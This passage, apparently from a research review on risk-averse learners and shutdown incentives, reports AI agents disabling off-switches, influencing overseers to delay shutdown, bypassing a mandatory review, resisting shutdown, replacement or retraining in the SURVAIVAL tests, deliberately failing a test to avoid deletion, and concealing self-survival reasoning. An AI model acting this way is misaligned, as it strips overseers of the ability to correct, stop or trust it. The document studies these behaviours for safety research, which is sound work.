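In the fourth condition, the total includes simulated reward because the agent's body spent 263 steps away from its cell or on the way back.

In the last condition, the agent could have gained almost 200 points by disabling the button, but it did not learn to do so in 10,000 trials. When Riedl and Harrison moved the button and stopped deducting points outside the rewarded cell, the agent disabled the button every time under the same design. It still left the button alone in the version with gradual return. An agent that leaves its switch alone may not have found the better policy yet, especially if the relevant losses are rare.

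The virtual world has an advantage for tail-focused learners because it supplies a complete return for every interrupted episode. It can therefore work with methods that score whole episodes, which the truncation remedy cannot. But it leaves the tail unchanged only if the simulated remainder of an episode has the same distribution, not just the same mean, as the real remainder would have had, given everything that happened before the press.

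Riedl and Harrison note that an agent may learn to interrupt itself if the task is significantly easier in simulation. For a tail-focused learner, the frequency of rare failures in the simulation matters most. Suppose that 1% of real shifts return −100 and the rest return 42, but the simulation reproduces only half of the failures. Spending a whole shift in simulation is then worth an extra 0.71 points to a risk-neutral learner, and an extra 7.1 points at α = 0.1 or 71 points at α = 0.01 to a tail-focused one. Engineers would therefore have to model failures far more accurately for a tail-focused learner than for a risk-neutral one, even though they have the least data on failures.

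The timing of real interruptions makes this harder, because operators tend to press the button when something is about to go wrong. If a robot is heading for a collision when it is interrupted, the simulated robot must still collide and receive the usual penalty. If the simulation started from a safe position instead, interruption would spare the robot its worst outcomes, and a tail-focused robot would have a strong incentive to get itself interrupted.

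The return to the real body also needs a stricter rule. Two states can offer the same immediate reward but have return distributions with very different tails, so the switch should wait until the real and simulated states have the same distribution of future returns. A learner with a running target would also have to subtract the simulated rewards from that target. Riedl and Harrison's gridworld does not test these requirements because it has no rare failures and only one source of positive reward.

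### Training for indifference to episode length

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) train an agent to have no preference between episodes of different lengths, so that it has no reason to give anything up to get a longer one. By their definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

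Their reward function is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same gridworld many times in a row, without being able to observe which run it is on or what it did before. In run i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is the number of earlier runs that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ = 0.9, there are two lengths, and the first two runs were long. In the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for another long run and 1.11 for a short one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it has no memory of earlier runs, so it has to choose at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy with the highest expected return over a series of runs chooses all lengths with equal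 probability and collects as much as possible within each.

They measure *neutrality*, the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two lengths. They also measure *usefulness*, the fraction of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

In the first tests, a tabular agent could step on a button to delay the end of the run and reach a more valuable coin. Agents with an ordinary reward almost always pressed the button, and scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness. DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. With λ = 0.9, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as the other. A score of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since an agent that chooses one run length 89% of the time reaches it.

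Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks and to gridworlds that the agents had not seen in training. They used A2C and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, from June 2026, adds two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These models chose among described options, such as writing a better memo with extra runtime or a weaker one without it. The comparison is with an ordinary reward for the gridworld agents and with the original model for the language models:

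| Agent | Neutrality without DReST | With DReST | Usefulness without DReST | With DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.009 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.709 | 0.999 | 0.944 | 1.000 |

The PPO agent with DReST did worse than the ordinary PPO agent on the training gridworlds (a usefulness of 0.886 against 0.947) but better on new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choices reduce overfitting. The usefulness score does not measure the loss of performance that Thorstad objects to, because an agent that collects the small coin in a short run gets the maximum score even if a long run offered a much larger coin.

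Choosing at random between lengths is also different from leaving an off-switch alone. Inferring the second from the first requires assuming that an agent with no preference between two outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely. To test this assumption, Cullen and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B the option of influencing a human overseer to delay its shutdown. Influencing the overseer raised the expected number of coins overall but lowered the number for any given shutdown time. The model chose to do so on 91% of prompts after ordinary training and on 47% after DReST.

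The June tests used 500 prompts with the same structure but no overseer. DReST training roughly halved the average probability that a model would pay to influence shutdown: Qwen's went down to 0.30, from 0.62, and Llama's to 0.23, from 0.42. Before training, influencing shutdown was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts, and afterwards it almost never was. These results are encouraging, but Qwen would still influence its shutdown about three times in ten if its answers were sampled. Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score for every shutdown time, so part of the effect may be a general tendency to avoid that option.

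A strongly tail-focused agent would pass these tests without any DReST training. In one of the overseer prompts, leaving the overseer alone gives 21 coins with probability 0.9 and 46 otherwise, while influencing the overseer gives 8 coins with probability 0.25 and 30 otherwise. The means are 23.5 and 24.5, so a risk-neutral agent chooses influence. At α = 0.1, leaving the overseer alone has a value of 21 and influence has a value of 8, and any agent with α below about 0.61 leaves the overseer alone. Influence lowers the score for each shutdown time without ruling out an early shutdown, so it always makes the worst case worse. The tests therefore cannot distinguish an agent that is neutral about shutdown from one that is very cautious. Prompts where influence makes early shutdown impossible would distinguish them.

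### Comparing only episodes of equal length

A designer could borrow the idea behind DReST and compute a separate CVaR for each episode length. A shift that the operator stops after five steps would then be compared only with other five-step shifts. The probability of a stop would no longer affect the score, so the robot would gain nothing by blocking the button. If the designer pooled all lengths into one CVaR, the stopped shifts would again fall in the tail.

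However, separate tails would give a tail-focused robot a strong reason to seek interruption whenever it expected a bad result. Suppose that 10% of full-length shifts go badly and return 10 instead of 42, and that the robot can tell in advance which ones. If it provokes the operator into stopping it on those shifts, they leave the full-length group, which raises the group's mean by 3.2 points and its CVaR at α = 0.1 by 32. The stopped shifts need not look worse if bad shifts start out like the others. Causal indifference avoids this problem because the designer sets the shutdown request by assumption, instead of sorting episodes by what actually happened.

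The DReST formula would also need changes to handle negative rewards. It shrinks the reward when the agent repeats a trajectory length too often, but shrinking a negative reward makes it better, so an agent with negative returns would have an incentive to repeat lengths. This problem does not arise in the gridworld tests because their coin rewards are never negative.

The optimality theorem concerns expected return and can fail for CVaR. With two runs and λ = 0.9, always choosing the same length gives a total of 1.95 for certain. Choosing at random gives 1.95 half the time and 2.05 the other half, so an agent with α up to 0.5 has no incentive to randomise. The 2026 tests used series of 32 runs, in which a random chooser almost never picks the same length every time, so an agent with α = 0.1 would do better by randomising. An agent that considers only the worst case would still be indifferent.

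### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a run of any of these environments with a CVaR or worst-case learner. Compute requirements are unlikely to be the reason, since Cullen and colleagues trained their gridworld agents for 100 million steps on laptops in 8 to 27 hours.

A natural starting point is Langlois and Everitt's version of the off-switch gridworld, without discounting, where suitable values of α are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. If the interruption counts as part of the dynamics, the learners should start disabling the switch when the probability of interruption exceeds 2.8%, 1.4%, 0.7% and 0.28% respectively. These thresholds separate interruption probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, so each increase should lead one more learner to disable the switch. A probability of zero would serve as a control.

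The experimenter should run every condition twice, storing the executed action in one version and the intended action in the other. At a 1% chance of interruption and α = 0.1 for the CVaR learners, the theory predicts:

| Learner | Executed action stored | Intended action stored |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Leaves the switch | Leaves the switch |
| Empirical Sarsa | Leaves the switch | Leaves the switch |
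| Nested CVaR, best next action | Leaves the switch | Disables it |
| Nested CVaR, executed next action | Disables it | Disables it |
| Static CVaR, running target | Leaves the switch | Disables it |
| Static CVaR, whole episodes | Disables it | Disables it |

The main measure would be the share of runs, out of perhaps 100 per condition, in which the final policy presses the button with exploration turned off. A dummy button at the same distance would show how often agents press a button for no reason. Lengthening the detour would show the most points each learner will give up to reach the button, which should be about 14 for the learners in the table that disable the switch. Exploration has to shrink towards zero during training, because random moves also produce bad episodes and would shift the thresholds.

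This layout has only one possible interruption, so it cannot distinguish static from nested objectives. A variant could use a chain of three events, each with a 10% chance, such as the operator walking over, reaching for the button and pressing it. If the stop counts as part of the dynamics and α = 0.1, a learner with a static objective should leave the switch alone, while one with a nested objective should disable it.

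Neural-network learners could be tested once the tabular results are clear. *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2020) combines a distributional learner with CVaR and policy gradients. Godbout, Raparthy and Durand (2021), in *ACReL*, train a policy against an adversary and prove that the policy approaches the best one for CVaR as the two approach equilibrium. Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, add a CVaR constraint to PPO. A constraint would give less informative results than an objective, because the agent's choice would depend on the threshold the designer set. At a 1% chance of interruption and α = 0.1, not pressing the button has a CVaR of 27.8, so the agent would press it if the designer required a CVaR of at least 30, but not if the designer required only 20.

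How the learner represents the tail of the return distribution also matters. In a simulated car test, *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a method that assumes normally distributed returns underestimated the risk of driving fast, while one that learned the full distribution kept to a safe speed. In the off-switch gridworld, where returns are either 42 or −100, a normal approximation can instead overestimate the risk. At α = 0.1, it would make the agent disable the switch once the probability of interruption reached about 0.025%, a tenth of the correct threshold.

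Rainbow's memory would need to change as well. It held the latest 10,000 steps, which would include only about six interrupted episodes if the interruption probability were 0.5%. Rainbow also replays surprising steps more often, and unless the experimenter corrects for this, it will overestimate how common interruptions are.

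## Experiments with risk-averse learners whose episodes can end early

No one has run the off-switch experiment yet, so the nearest evidence comes from tasks where a fall, a crash or an impatient observer ends the episode and the agent loses the rest of its reward. Risk-neutral learners also learn to avoid such endings, and it is less clear how much risk aversion adds.

### An observer who loses patience

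Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a passenger who tolerates some bad driving by an autonomous car but eventually ends the ride. Each action has a cost that the agent cannot see, and the costs add up. If the total so far is C, the observer ends the episode at the current step with probability

1/(1 + exp(b − C))

where b measures the observer's patience. The agent collects nothing after the stop. They call this a *Termination Markov Decision Process*.

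If b = 5 and each mistake adds 1 to the total, the chance of a stop at each step is 0.7% for a driver who has made no mistakes, 12% after three mistakes and 50% after five.

The agent can estimate the hidden costs because every step without a stop is also evidence about them. The algorithm, TermPG, uses three neural networks to predict the costs and gives the policy the predicted total as an extra input. It also replaces the constant discount factor with the estimated probability that the episode continues. In the example, this *dynamic discount factor* is 0.993 when the driver has made no mistakes and 0.88 after three. Because the factor falls with every mistake, the agent has a reason to drive in a way the passenger accepts.

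Tennenholtz and colleagues tested TermPG in a driving game that rewards overtaking. In one version the passenger dislikes coins on the road and becomes more likely to end the ride as the car collects them. For another, five people watched recorded driving and stopped it when they felt "continual discomfort", and a model trained on 512 of these stops played the passenger. They also added hidden costs to MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. In Breakout, for example, the observer dislikes a paddle that stays at the side of the screen. The mean rewards were:

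| Learner | Driving, coins | Driving, human stops | Space Invaders | Seaquest | Breakout | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Same, with a penalty for each stop | 5.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| TermPG, constant discount factor | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

TermPG maximises the mean return, so none of this requires risk aversion. If anything, its estimates of the chance of being stopped are optimistic, because it uses the lowest of its three cost predictions. Tennenholtz and colleagues report rewards but not how often the observer stopped each agent. The higher rewards probably come from later stops, although an agent could also collect more reward per step.

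Making the agent more averse to the observer's displeasure had mixed effects. Subtracting the predicted cost from the reward at every step raised the score from 8.3 to 11.8 with human stops, but lowered it from 8.7 to 6.0 with coins and from 8.2 to 2.3 in Breakout.

### Early endings as a training method

Designers often use early endings on purpose. In Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, a supervisor presses an emergency stop whenever the robot enters a state that an expert would rarely visit. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so ending the episode with no further reward is the largest possible penalty. The robot learns to avoid the states that trigger the stop, and it learns faster, in some tests at least ten times faster, because it has fewer states to explore.

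They also bound how much the stops can lower the best policy's return. For example, if the expert's probabilities of visiting each forbidden state add up to 1% and episodes last 100 steps, the best policy's return under the stops is at most one point below the expert's.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, use early termination to handle safety constraints. Their *early-terminated* version of a task ends the episode, with a final reward r_e, as soon as the agent breaks a constraint. They prove that in deterministic environments, if r_e is low enough, the best policy for this version is also the best policy for the original task among those that respect the constraint. An ordinary risk-neutral algorithm can therefore solve a constrained problem.

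An agent whose episodes keep ending early sees little of the environment, so Sun and colleagues gave the agent a recurrent network that summarises its recent experience. In an easy maze with lava, this agent succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, while the same algorithm without the network succeeded in 2 of 10. In a hard maze, the agent succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the algorithm without the network again succeeded in 2. Two standard methods for constrained learning succeeded in at most 4 of 10 runs in either maze.

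They also trained simulated walking robots after removing the usual bonus for staying upright. The robots learned to walk when a fall ended the episode, but not when the episode continued after a fall. The loss of forward progress was therefore enough to teach them not to fall, but Sun and colleagues attribute the learning mostly to the smaller set of states the robots had to explore.

A recent method replaces the sudden ending with a gradual one. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assign each step a continuation probability that shrinks as the agent exceeds its limits:

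q = exp(−λ × size of the violation)

The learner multiplies both the current reward and the discount factor by q. With λ = 1, a violation of 0.5 gives q = 0.61, so the reward at that step and all later rewards count for 39% less. In one version of the algorithm, the simulation continues after the imagined ending, but the learner gets no more credit for reward.

This version matched the most natural gait of an established method on a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles and limits on forces, speeds and muscle use. It reached its best gait after 21 million steps, while the other method took 90 million.

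The objective rewards survival but does not focus on the tail of worst outcomes. The survival probability for a total violation of G is exp(−λG), which is close to zero for moderately large violations, so larger ones barely reduce it further. With λ = 1, a guaranteed violation of 2 gives a survival probability of 0.14. An even chance of 0 or 4 gives 0.51, so the learner prefers the gamble, although a learner concerned with the worst case would not. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay the same while the average total violation grows without limit.

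### The sign of the reward

In all these tasks, whether the agent prolongs the episode depends on whether further steps bring positive or negative reward. Adding a constant to the reward of every step does not change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, but an agent that can influence the length receives the constant again for each extra step. Milosevic and colleagues show that in their framework a constant κ adds κ times the survival probability to the objective. Their humanoid minimises effort f, but they write its reward as 1 − f, and the added 1 gives it a reason to survive.

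Suppose a walking robot can choose between two gaits for a run of 100 steps. The careful gait takes 0.4 units of effort per step and never leads to a fall. The easy gait takes 0.3 units, but on 10% of runs the robot falls after ten steps and the episode ends. The returns under the two ways of writing the reward are:

| | Reward 1 − f | Reward −f |
|---|---|---|
| Careful gait, every run | 60 | −40 |
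| Easy gait, no fall | 70 | −30 |
| Easy gait, fall | 7 | −3 |
| Easy gait, mean | 63.7 | −27.3 |
| Easy gait, CVaR at α = 0.1 | 7 | −30 |

With positive rewards, a risk-neutral learner chooses the easy gait and a learner with α = 0.1 chooses the careful one, so risk aversion prevents falls. With negative rewards, both learners choose the easy gait. Its highest returns then come from runs that end in a fall, and either learner would get an even higher return by falling immediately.

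Focusing on the worst returns can even strengthen a learner's incentive to end an episode. Suppose that, with negative rewards, an attempt to fall succeeds on 90% of runs, for a return of −3, and fails on the rest, for −30. A risk-neutral learner would give up to 2.7 points of return to guarantee the fall, while the learner with α = 0.1 would give up to 27.

The low final reward in Sun and colleagues' theorem guards against this problem. In their maze, episodes last 32 steps, and the agent loses 0.1 points per step until it reaches the goal, which is worth 30. An agent that wanders for all 32 steps without finding the goal gets −3.2, while one that steps into the lava after eight steps gets −0.8 if r_e is zero. The best policy is still to head for the goal, but an agent that has not found it would learn to enter the lava unless r_e were below −2.4.

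### Learners that focus on bad outcomes

Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, tested explicit risk aversion on six Atari games. Their network takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs the corresponding quantile of the return. The agent can choose actions by their mean return, averaging the outputs for numbers drawn at random from the whole range, or by CVaR at α = 0.1, drawing numbers only from 0 to 0.1. It does this in every state, so this is the fixed approach, which does not necessarily maximise the CVaR of the whole game.

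Two risk-averse versions did much better than the risk-neutral agent on Asterix and Assault, even though the comparison used average scores. The more risk-averse version (α = 0.1) lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders. A risk-seeking version did significantly worse than the risk-neutral agent on three of the six games.

Dabney and colleagues say it remains open why risk aversion helped. They suggest it may act as a rule of thumb to "stay alive longer", which often brings more points. That would fit the calculations for positive rewards, but Dabney and colleagues report scores, not game lengths. An agent could also raise its average score by learning more accurate values or exploring differently.

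CVaR training on whole episodes has another problem when many of them end early. Suppose a robot falls on 30% of runs, for a return of 7, and otherwise returns 70. At α = 0.1, the value-at-risk is 7 and no run returns less, so the CVaR gradient gives the learner no signal. Halving the rate of falls would raise the mean return by about 9.5 points but leave CVaR at 7. CVaR rises above 7 only when fewer than 10% of runs end in a fall, and at 5% it is 38.5.

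Successful runs contribute nothing to the gradient, so the robot cannot learn from them how to avoid falling. In practice some falls happen later than others, and the learner would get a signal from the earliest ones. It might then learn to fall a little later but just as often, which would look like longer survival in a plot of episode lengths.

In *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization*, Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues (2023) use a gentler weighting that keeps some of the signal from good runs. They sort each batch of 30 episodes by return and give the worse ones more weight. With their pessimistic setting, an episode at the 5th percentile has about five times the weight of one at the 95th. They tested this in six tasks where simulated robots move among obstacles and lose a fixed amount of reward for each adverse event. Pessimistic weighting reduced the losses from these events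 and raised the total reward.

This is better evidence that aversion to bad episodes changes behaviour, because scores rose and adverse events also became less harmful. But it concerns penalties in the reward, whereas an early ending also removes every later chance to earn or lose points.

Rare endings need another method, since a batch of 30 episodes may contain none. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fit a curve to the larger losses and extrapolate to the extreme ones. This reduced losses in extreme market scenarios, but their financial hedging task has a fixed length, so its episodes cannot end early.

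### Pessimism about missing data

The most detailed evidence on episode length comes from *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to actions whose consequences do not appear in the recordings. Like CVaR, this pessimism makes a learner avoid possible bad outcomes, but it does so because the learner doesn't know what an action will lead to, whereas CVaR guards against bad luck even when the learner knows its probability.

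In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards: zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. The true reward for the one-legged hopper includes a point for every step it stays upright, so the negated reward penalises staying upright.

The table shows how many steps the hopper lasted, out of a maximum of 1,000. ATAC is an algorithm proven to be pessimistic, and CQL is a popular alternative. The last column shows results for training on the true reward with the recorded falls removed from the data. Li and colleagues also removed the falls when training on the wrong rewards.

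| Algorithm and recordings | In the recordings | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward | True reward, falls left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC, mediocre hopper | 457 | 808 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 | 840 |
| ATAC, random movements | 22 | 79 | 714 | 553 | 959 | 567 |
| CQL, mixed policies | 197 | 802 | 25 | 218 | 154 | 116 |

With the mediocre recordings, ATAC kept the hopper upright for almost the whole episode even when the reward favoured falling. Li and colleagues call this a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises the recorded reward subject to a hidden constraint to stay in situations that the recordings cover. Recordings stop when the hopper falls, so staying in covered situations means staying upright.

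The effect depends on the recordings. Episodes of a third simulated robot, the half-cheetah, always last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate quality. There, training with wrong rewards usually produced policies no better than imitation. CQL mostly failed with wrong rewards on the hopper and the two-legged walker, so a pessimistic design does not guarantee survival.

The second row also shows that the treatment of falls can matter more than the reward. With the true reward, leaving the recorded falls out of the data raised survival from 79 steps to 567. Li and colleagues tuned the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, choosing the settings with the best scores, so the table does not show whether making the same algorithm more pessimistic lengthens episodes.

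Li and colleagues left the falls out of the data because a recorded ending is itself a known situation. If the data include falls that end the episode, with nothing after them, a pessimistic learner can stay in known situations for ever by falling.

They used this effect deliberately in tasks for a simulated robot arm, where they marked reaching the goal as the end of the episode. Failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. Under the random and negated rewards, every extra step brought a reward of zero or more, so failed attempts had higher recorded returns than successful ones. Even though ending the episode gave up reward, the two algorithms with proven pessimism reached the goal about as often as a policy that imitated the recordings, and sometimes more often.

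For a pessimistic learner, the lesson from time limits partly reverses when an operator stops the episode. An ordinary bootstrapping learner has no reason to avoid a stop recorded as a truncation, because it replaces the lost reward with an estimate. A pessimistic learner does the same, but its estimate is very low if no recorded episode continues from that state, so it would avoid the stop. If the code records a termination instead, the learner has no later reward to estimate and applies no penalty for missing data. It may then accept the stop or even seek it, depending on the reward it would give up. This is a deduction from Li and colleagues' results, which do not include an operator.

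### Avoiding the trigger and disabling the switch

The agents in these experiments could avoid coins, lava and falls, but they had no off switch they could disable. Avoiding whatever triggers an interruption is often what the designer wants. For example, a passenger who ends a ride hopes the car will drive better next time, and a car that does so has learned from the interruption without resisting it.

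Nor can we assume that a learner that tries harder to avoid triggers will try harder to disable a switch. Tennenholtz and colleagues' model gives a counterexample. Take the observer with b = 5, a ride of 100 steps and a reward of 1 per step, and suppose that the observer never forgets a mistake. One mistake at the start raises the chance of a stop from 0.7% to 1.8% per step. The definitions of the objectives then give the most points that each learner would sacrifice:

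| Learner | To avoid the one mistake | To disable the observer before any mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 27 | 27 |
| Nested CVaR, α = 0.1 | 9 | 85 |
| Static CVaR, α = 0.1 | 5 | 92 |

The tail-focused learners give up less to avoid the mistake because they already value the ride as though the observer will end it early. Even without mistakes, the ride is worth only 15 points to the nested learner and 8 to the static one, so they have little to lose from a mistake. Disabling the observer makes all 100 points certain. An experiment that measured only how carefully these agents drive could therefore rank them in the wrong order for off-switch safety.

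TermPG would not distinguish the two kinds of behaviour. The model allows negative costs for good driving that makes up for earlier mistakes. If the car could cover the passenger's camera, and stops became rarer when it did, the networks would assign a negative cost to covering the camera too.

An offline learner might behave differently. If the off-switch is never disabled in the recorded episodes, the learner has no data on what happens when it is, and a sufficiently pessimistic learner would leave it alone. A few recordings of a disabled switch could change this, since those episodes would tend to be longer and, with positive rewards, more valuable. In the simplest algorithm that Li and colleagues use, the penalty for an action shrinks with the square root of the number of times it appears in the data, so an action that appears four times has five times the penalty of one that appears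 a hundred times. Experimenters could test this prediction in the off-switch gridworld by varying the share of recorded episodes in which the agent presses the button that disables the switch.

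## Tests of language models: risk attitudes and shutdown

Experimenters wrote the objectives for the learners discussed so far. A language model acting as an agent has no written objective that anyone can inspect, so researchers have to use its behavior to infer its attitudes to risk and to being stopped.

### Language models in the off-switch gridworld

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted Leike and colleagues' gridworlds to text and tested four models on them. The prompt showed the grid, named the agent's symbol and listed the four moves. It did not mention a goal or a reward, or explain what the button does. Each model played 100 episodes of at most 50 steps.

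The paper reports rewards, not button presses, but we can infer from the rewards roughly how often a model pressed the button. An agent that always takes the direct route gets 42 if it isn't interrupted and −50 if it is, for a mean of about −4. An agent that always presses the button gets about 38. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had a mean return of −1.6, so it must have left the button alone nearly every time. Its written reasoning shows that it did so because it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect. After the tile stopped it, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

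GPT-4.1-mini had the lowest score, −46.6. In two of its five batches, every episode returned exactly −50, so the model never reached the goal in those batches. If a model can't navigate the grid, its scores don't show whether it would resist interruption.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller Qwen2.5 models with reinforcement learning, though not on the off-switch task. In one task, the agent loses a point for each step it takes on an island, and the episode ends when it reaches either the goal or the surrounding water. The models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, because ending the episode quickly lost fewer points than wandering. Negative rewards thus gave these language models the same incentive to end an episode early that they give simple learners.

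In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Víctor Gallego gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash more information. The prompts explained how each grid worked but not what was dangerous, and the model planned a whole episode in one go. In two of the four conditions, the model also reviewed its episodes after each round and rewrote its own instructions. It saw only the rewards in one of these two conditions, and in the other it also got a warning whenever a step was dangerous, which here meant stepping on the button.

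Gallego also wrote an office version of the task, in which the agent deploys software. A mandatory review halts half of all deployments, and the agent can bypass it. The table gives the median number of button presses or bypasses in the final round:

| Condition | Claude, button (3 episodes) | Gemini, button (3 episodes) | Claude, bypass (5 episodes) | Gemini, bypass (5 episodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
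| Fixed prompt | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed prompt, step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Review of rewards only | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Review of rewards and warnings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without warnings, Claude took the longer route through the button in every uninterrupted episode. With warnings, it stopped doing so after one round, and it still avoided the button when half of the harmless steps also triggered warnings. Gallego argues that reviewing rewards alone makes agents less safe. That holds in some of the other tasks, but in the deployment task, reviewing rewards alone was enough to stop Claude from bypassing the review.

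Claude wrote itself a rule that the button is "a dangerous hazard" and the interruption tile is safe. It had learned to avoid a tile that brought warnings, much as it would under a penalty for tampering. Somebody had to know beforehand that pressing the button was wrong.

The scores also suggest that pressing the button may not have protected the agent in this version. One rewards-only round averaged 25.3, the mean of two returns of 38 and one of zero, so Claude was apparently still interrupted sometimes while planning to press the button. In any case, a 50% chance of interruption is too high to distinguish a risk-averse agent from a risk-neutral one.

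### Decisions about the agent itself

In *SURVAIVAL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios closer to real work. A simulated human raises a problem, the agent investigates with its tools, and the human then leaves the decision to the agent. The right decision leads to the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent has to file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks.

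A second language model judged whether the agent tried to prevent, delay or reverse the desired outcome, and fixed rules checked the tool log to see whether the outcome happened. Agents showed such *self-preservation* in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes, and in 70% of those the outcome never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Requests to give up access or computing power met the most resistance, at 69%, while requests to accept shutdown ranked near the middle.

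For 12 scenarios, Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote variants that each weaken one of eight pressures on the agent. The first row below gives rates with all the pressures at full strength, and the others give changes in percentage points for four of the variants:

| Variant | Self-preservation | Outcome blocked | Agent cites its own fate | Agent cites the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pressures high | 30% | 24% | 10% | 12% |
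| Lower stakes: restriction instead of permanent deletion | −9 | −12 | −7 | 0 |
| Lower "stochasticity": the work gets done without the agent | −8 | −8 | 0 | −6 |
| Less autonomy: the prompt and the human spell out the first steps | −8 | −7 | 0 | −6 |
| The human puts the people at risk first | −5 | −7 | +1 | −6 |

Individual models differed widely from these averages. Lower stakes reduced blocked outcomes by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results hardly changed under any of the eight variants.

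Agents cited their own fate in 37% of all self-preservation cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. However, the reason an agent gives a human may not be its actual reason. The model gpt-oss-120b resisted in 79 of the episodes with saved reasoning. In 35 of those 79, its reasoning was mainly about its own survival, but it told the human so in only 17 of the 35.

Comparing behaviour across conditions gives better evidence. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. But they protected an ordinary software tool from a cost cut at least as often as they protected themselves (64% against 51%, a difference that could be due to chance).

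### Whether risk attitude explains any of this

None of the variants changes the agent's own attitude to risk. "Stochasticity" is the chance that the work fails without the agent. When a reliable substitute takes over, a shutdown does less damage on average, so an agent that cares about the work should resist less whether it is risk-neutral or risk-averse. Lower stakes reduce the size of the loss, and the last variant changes how readily the human accepts harm.

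A better test would hold the average fixed and change the spread. Suppose one backup for the pharmacy agent would handle 30% of the prescriptions for certain after a shutdown, while another would have a 30% chance of handling all of them and otherwise handle none. A risk-neutral agent should resist shutdown equally in both cases. An agent with α = 0.1 should resist more with the second backup, because it values the first at 30% of the work and the second at nothing.

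Researchers could also measure risk attitudes separately. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares the value models place on gambles with the gambles' average payout. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at all stakes. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued small gambles at about 5% below their average payout, and gambles worth $10 million at about 15% below. GPT 5.6 Sol went from neutral to about 8% below as the stakes rose. The paper leaves the cause open but suggests that these models may be reproducing human patterns from their training data.

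Gemini 3.8 Flash is also one of the models that Zhang, Li and colleagues tested. Running both benchmarks on all 15 models would show whether the more risk-averse ones resist shutdown more. But models differ in so many other ways that a correlation would be weak evidence that risk aversion causes the resistance. Training one model to be more risk-averse and testing it before and after would give much stronger evidence.

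### The proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want developers to do such training for the sake of safety. In a research paper, Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they propose that AI systems should value extra money, computing power and other resources less and less as they acquire more. Their suggested utility function for wealth w in dollars is

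u(w) = 1 − e^(−βw)

with β = 0.01 as their running example. (They write α for β, which here would clash with the α of CVaR.) An AI that maximises the average of this function ranks gambles exactly as the entropic risk measure does, applied to wealth instead of return. It values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at about $38.

Suppose that such an AI has goals its developers did not intend, and that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.5. Success would bring it almost unlimited wealth and failure would leave it with nothing. Its developers offer to pay it x dollars if it cooperates, and it thinks there is a 51% chance that they will keep their word. Utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. Cooperating is worth more if

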